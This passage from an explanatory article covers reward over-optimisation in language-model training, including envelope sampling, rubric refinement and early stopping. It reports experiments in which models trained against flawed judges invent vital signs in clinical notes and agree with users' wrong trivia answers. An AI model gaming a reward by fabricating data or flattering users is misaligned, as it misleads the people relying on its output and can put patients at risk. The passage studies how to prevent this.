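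The difference is greater if there are many kinds of bad output and each label corrects the judge on only one of them. Suppose there are ten kinds, each making up 0.01% of ordinary outputs. Finding all ten takes about 29,000 labels on average, but would take only about 32 if each label were equally likely to go to any of the ten kinds or the good output. If the company corrects nine kinds and misses the tenth, training at *p* = 10 still produces bad outputs 69% of the time.

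### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues' method, envelope sampling, looks for outputs that training could make common. It has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from this copy, keeping rare ones more often than common ones.
3. Get expert labels for the outputs kept, and use them to correct the judge.
4. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

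The second step asks how common each output could become if the judge's scores changed. Suppose the copy gives an output with probability *s*, and correcting the judge could raise that output's score by at most *S* relative to the others. Its probability after training against the corrected judge could then reach

*s* / ( *s* + (1 − *s*) exp(−*pS*) )

The method samples outputs in proportion to this highest possible probability. If *pS* = 3 and the copy gives two outputs 90% and 10% of the time, their probabilities could reach 99% and 69%, so the method gives them about 59% and 41% of the labels. (The full formula also limits the average size of the correction.) Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this choice gives the best worst-case coverage, meaning it minimises the largest ratio between how often a trained model might give an output and how often the labels include it. The proof assumes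 both the true scores and the corrected judge stay within a known distance of the current judge, which a developer usually can't verify.

### Invented vital signs

The researchers tested the method on clinical notes. A small language model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge scored how completely each note covered nine elements, including vital signs. The judge gave credit for vital signs even if the model had made them up. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

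The researchers labelled just eight notes, taken either from the original model or by envelope sampling. Another language model used these labels to rewrite the judge's marking criteria, and the original model was then ready for training with DPO. The measure of truth was a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and not a panel of physicians. The table gives its quality scores, from 0 to 1, and the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs:

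| Training updates | Quality: ordinary labels | Quality: envelope labels | Invented signs: ordinary labels | Invented signs: envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

With ordinary labels, longer training made the notes worse than the untrained model's. Envelope labels prevented this, but raised quality by only about 0.01, well within the margin of error.

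The marking criteria rewritten after ordinary labels capped or reduced the score for notes with invented vital signs, while those rewritten after envelope labels gave such notes the lowest score for that element. In an earlier version of the experiment with older models, training against the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with at least three invented signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. Ordinary labels lowered that share only to 17.4%, and envelope labels to 0.2%.

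### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The second experiment was about sycophancy. A model answered trivia questions after the user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could choose only between the right answer and the user's. It had a short factual text to consult, so it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated the effect of training from the reweighting formula instead of training a network.

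At *p* = 4, training against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still 33.5%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels on answers drawn by envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

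A simpler option is to label the copy's outputs without favouring rare ones, which resembles one round of retraining a reward model. This did about as well as envelope sampling in both experiments. In the clinical notes experiment, after 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had at least three invented vital signs, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary labels.

The simpler option fails when the judge overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the judge gave them scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At *p* = 2, the output scored 8 becomes about 400 times as frequent as an initially equally common output scored 5, because exp(2 × 3) ≈ 403. Labels on the copy's outputs therefore corrected only one flaw, while 64 envelope labels removed nearly all the harm. However, envelope sampling can require a lot of computation. In this simulation, with five possible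 outputs, the simplest method would reject about 13 million outputs for each one it kept. The researchers have a method based on further training that needs less computation, but they haven't yet shown that it works for large language models.

### Better criteria for the best answers

New information can come from stronger language models as well as from experts. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use answers from stronger models to improve a reward's accuracy on the best answers. They argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in scoring those answers, because training makes high-scoring answers much more common.

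Their formula shows when this is true. Suppose an answer's true quality is its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1, and the proxy ranks some answers in reverse order. The table gives the average true rank after training with two strengths of KL penalty:

| Proxy | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.02 (2.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer in the right order | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.89 | 0.92 |
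| Bottom 90% reversed | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Errors among the top answers do more harm under the weaker penalty, but under the stronger one, errors among ordinary answers matter far more because the policy still gives many of them. So a developer who plans to stop early shouldn't concentrate only on the best answers. Reversing the top 10% is a fairly mild error, since every answer involved is good. A terrible answer with a top score, as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, does much more damage.

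Zhang and colleagues compute the reward from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each question with weights from 1 to 3. The score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 writes the first version from the question alone. It then compares the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by strong models, adds or changes criteria to tell them apart, and repeats the process with the new rubric. For one medical question, two answers gave the right diagnosis and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also gave credit for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

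The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health questions with several such rewards. The table's win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answer over that of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
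| Rubric refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four pairs of varied, excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Reward model trained on the starting model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on those and on excellent answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the results, so its errors wouldn't show up in the win rates. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because experts wrote the criteria. Those scores improved with the refined rubrics, but not when the researchers added excellent answers to an ordinary reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of those answers that raise GPT-4.1's ratings. They acknowledge that other researchers have trained reward models successfully on such answers, using up to 20 million examples instead of several thousand.

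The refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. In longer runs, performance peaked early and fell quickly with the first rubric, but fell only late in training with the best rubrics. Even these rubrics matched GPT-4.1's judgements on only 48% of pairs of high-quality answers, counting ties as errors, up from 40% for the first version. The method also needs answers from up to 16 leading models for each question, repeated rewriting of every rubric, and a language model to check every answer against each criterion during training.

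### What early stopping adds

Early stopping still helps when a correction is incomplete. Dandapanthula and colleagues' sycophancy experiment shows this most clearly, because they varied the optimisation pressure and the labels separately. The table gives the error rate after training, compared with 3.1% before it:

| Pressure *p* | No labels | 64 ordinary labels | 64 envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
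| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

Reducing the pressure from 4 to 1 without any labels helped more than adding 64 well-chosen labels at *p* = 4. Doing both helped even more, but every combination in the table left the model less accurate than before training. Training became worthwhile only with more labels; 256 envelope labels at *p* = 4 brought the error rate below its starting value.

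Choosing when to stop also requires labels, sometimes more than correcting the proxy does. In the clinical experiment, eight well-chosen labels were enough to rewrite the criteria. Stopping early instead would have required detecting a drop in quality from 0.663 to 0.589 between 32 and 64 updates. Even with 192 scored notes at each point, the margins of error were about 0.05 and 0.04. Counting invented vital signs would have shown the problem sooner, but only to someone who already knew to look for them.
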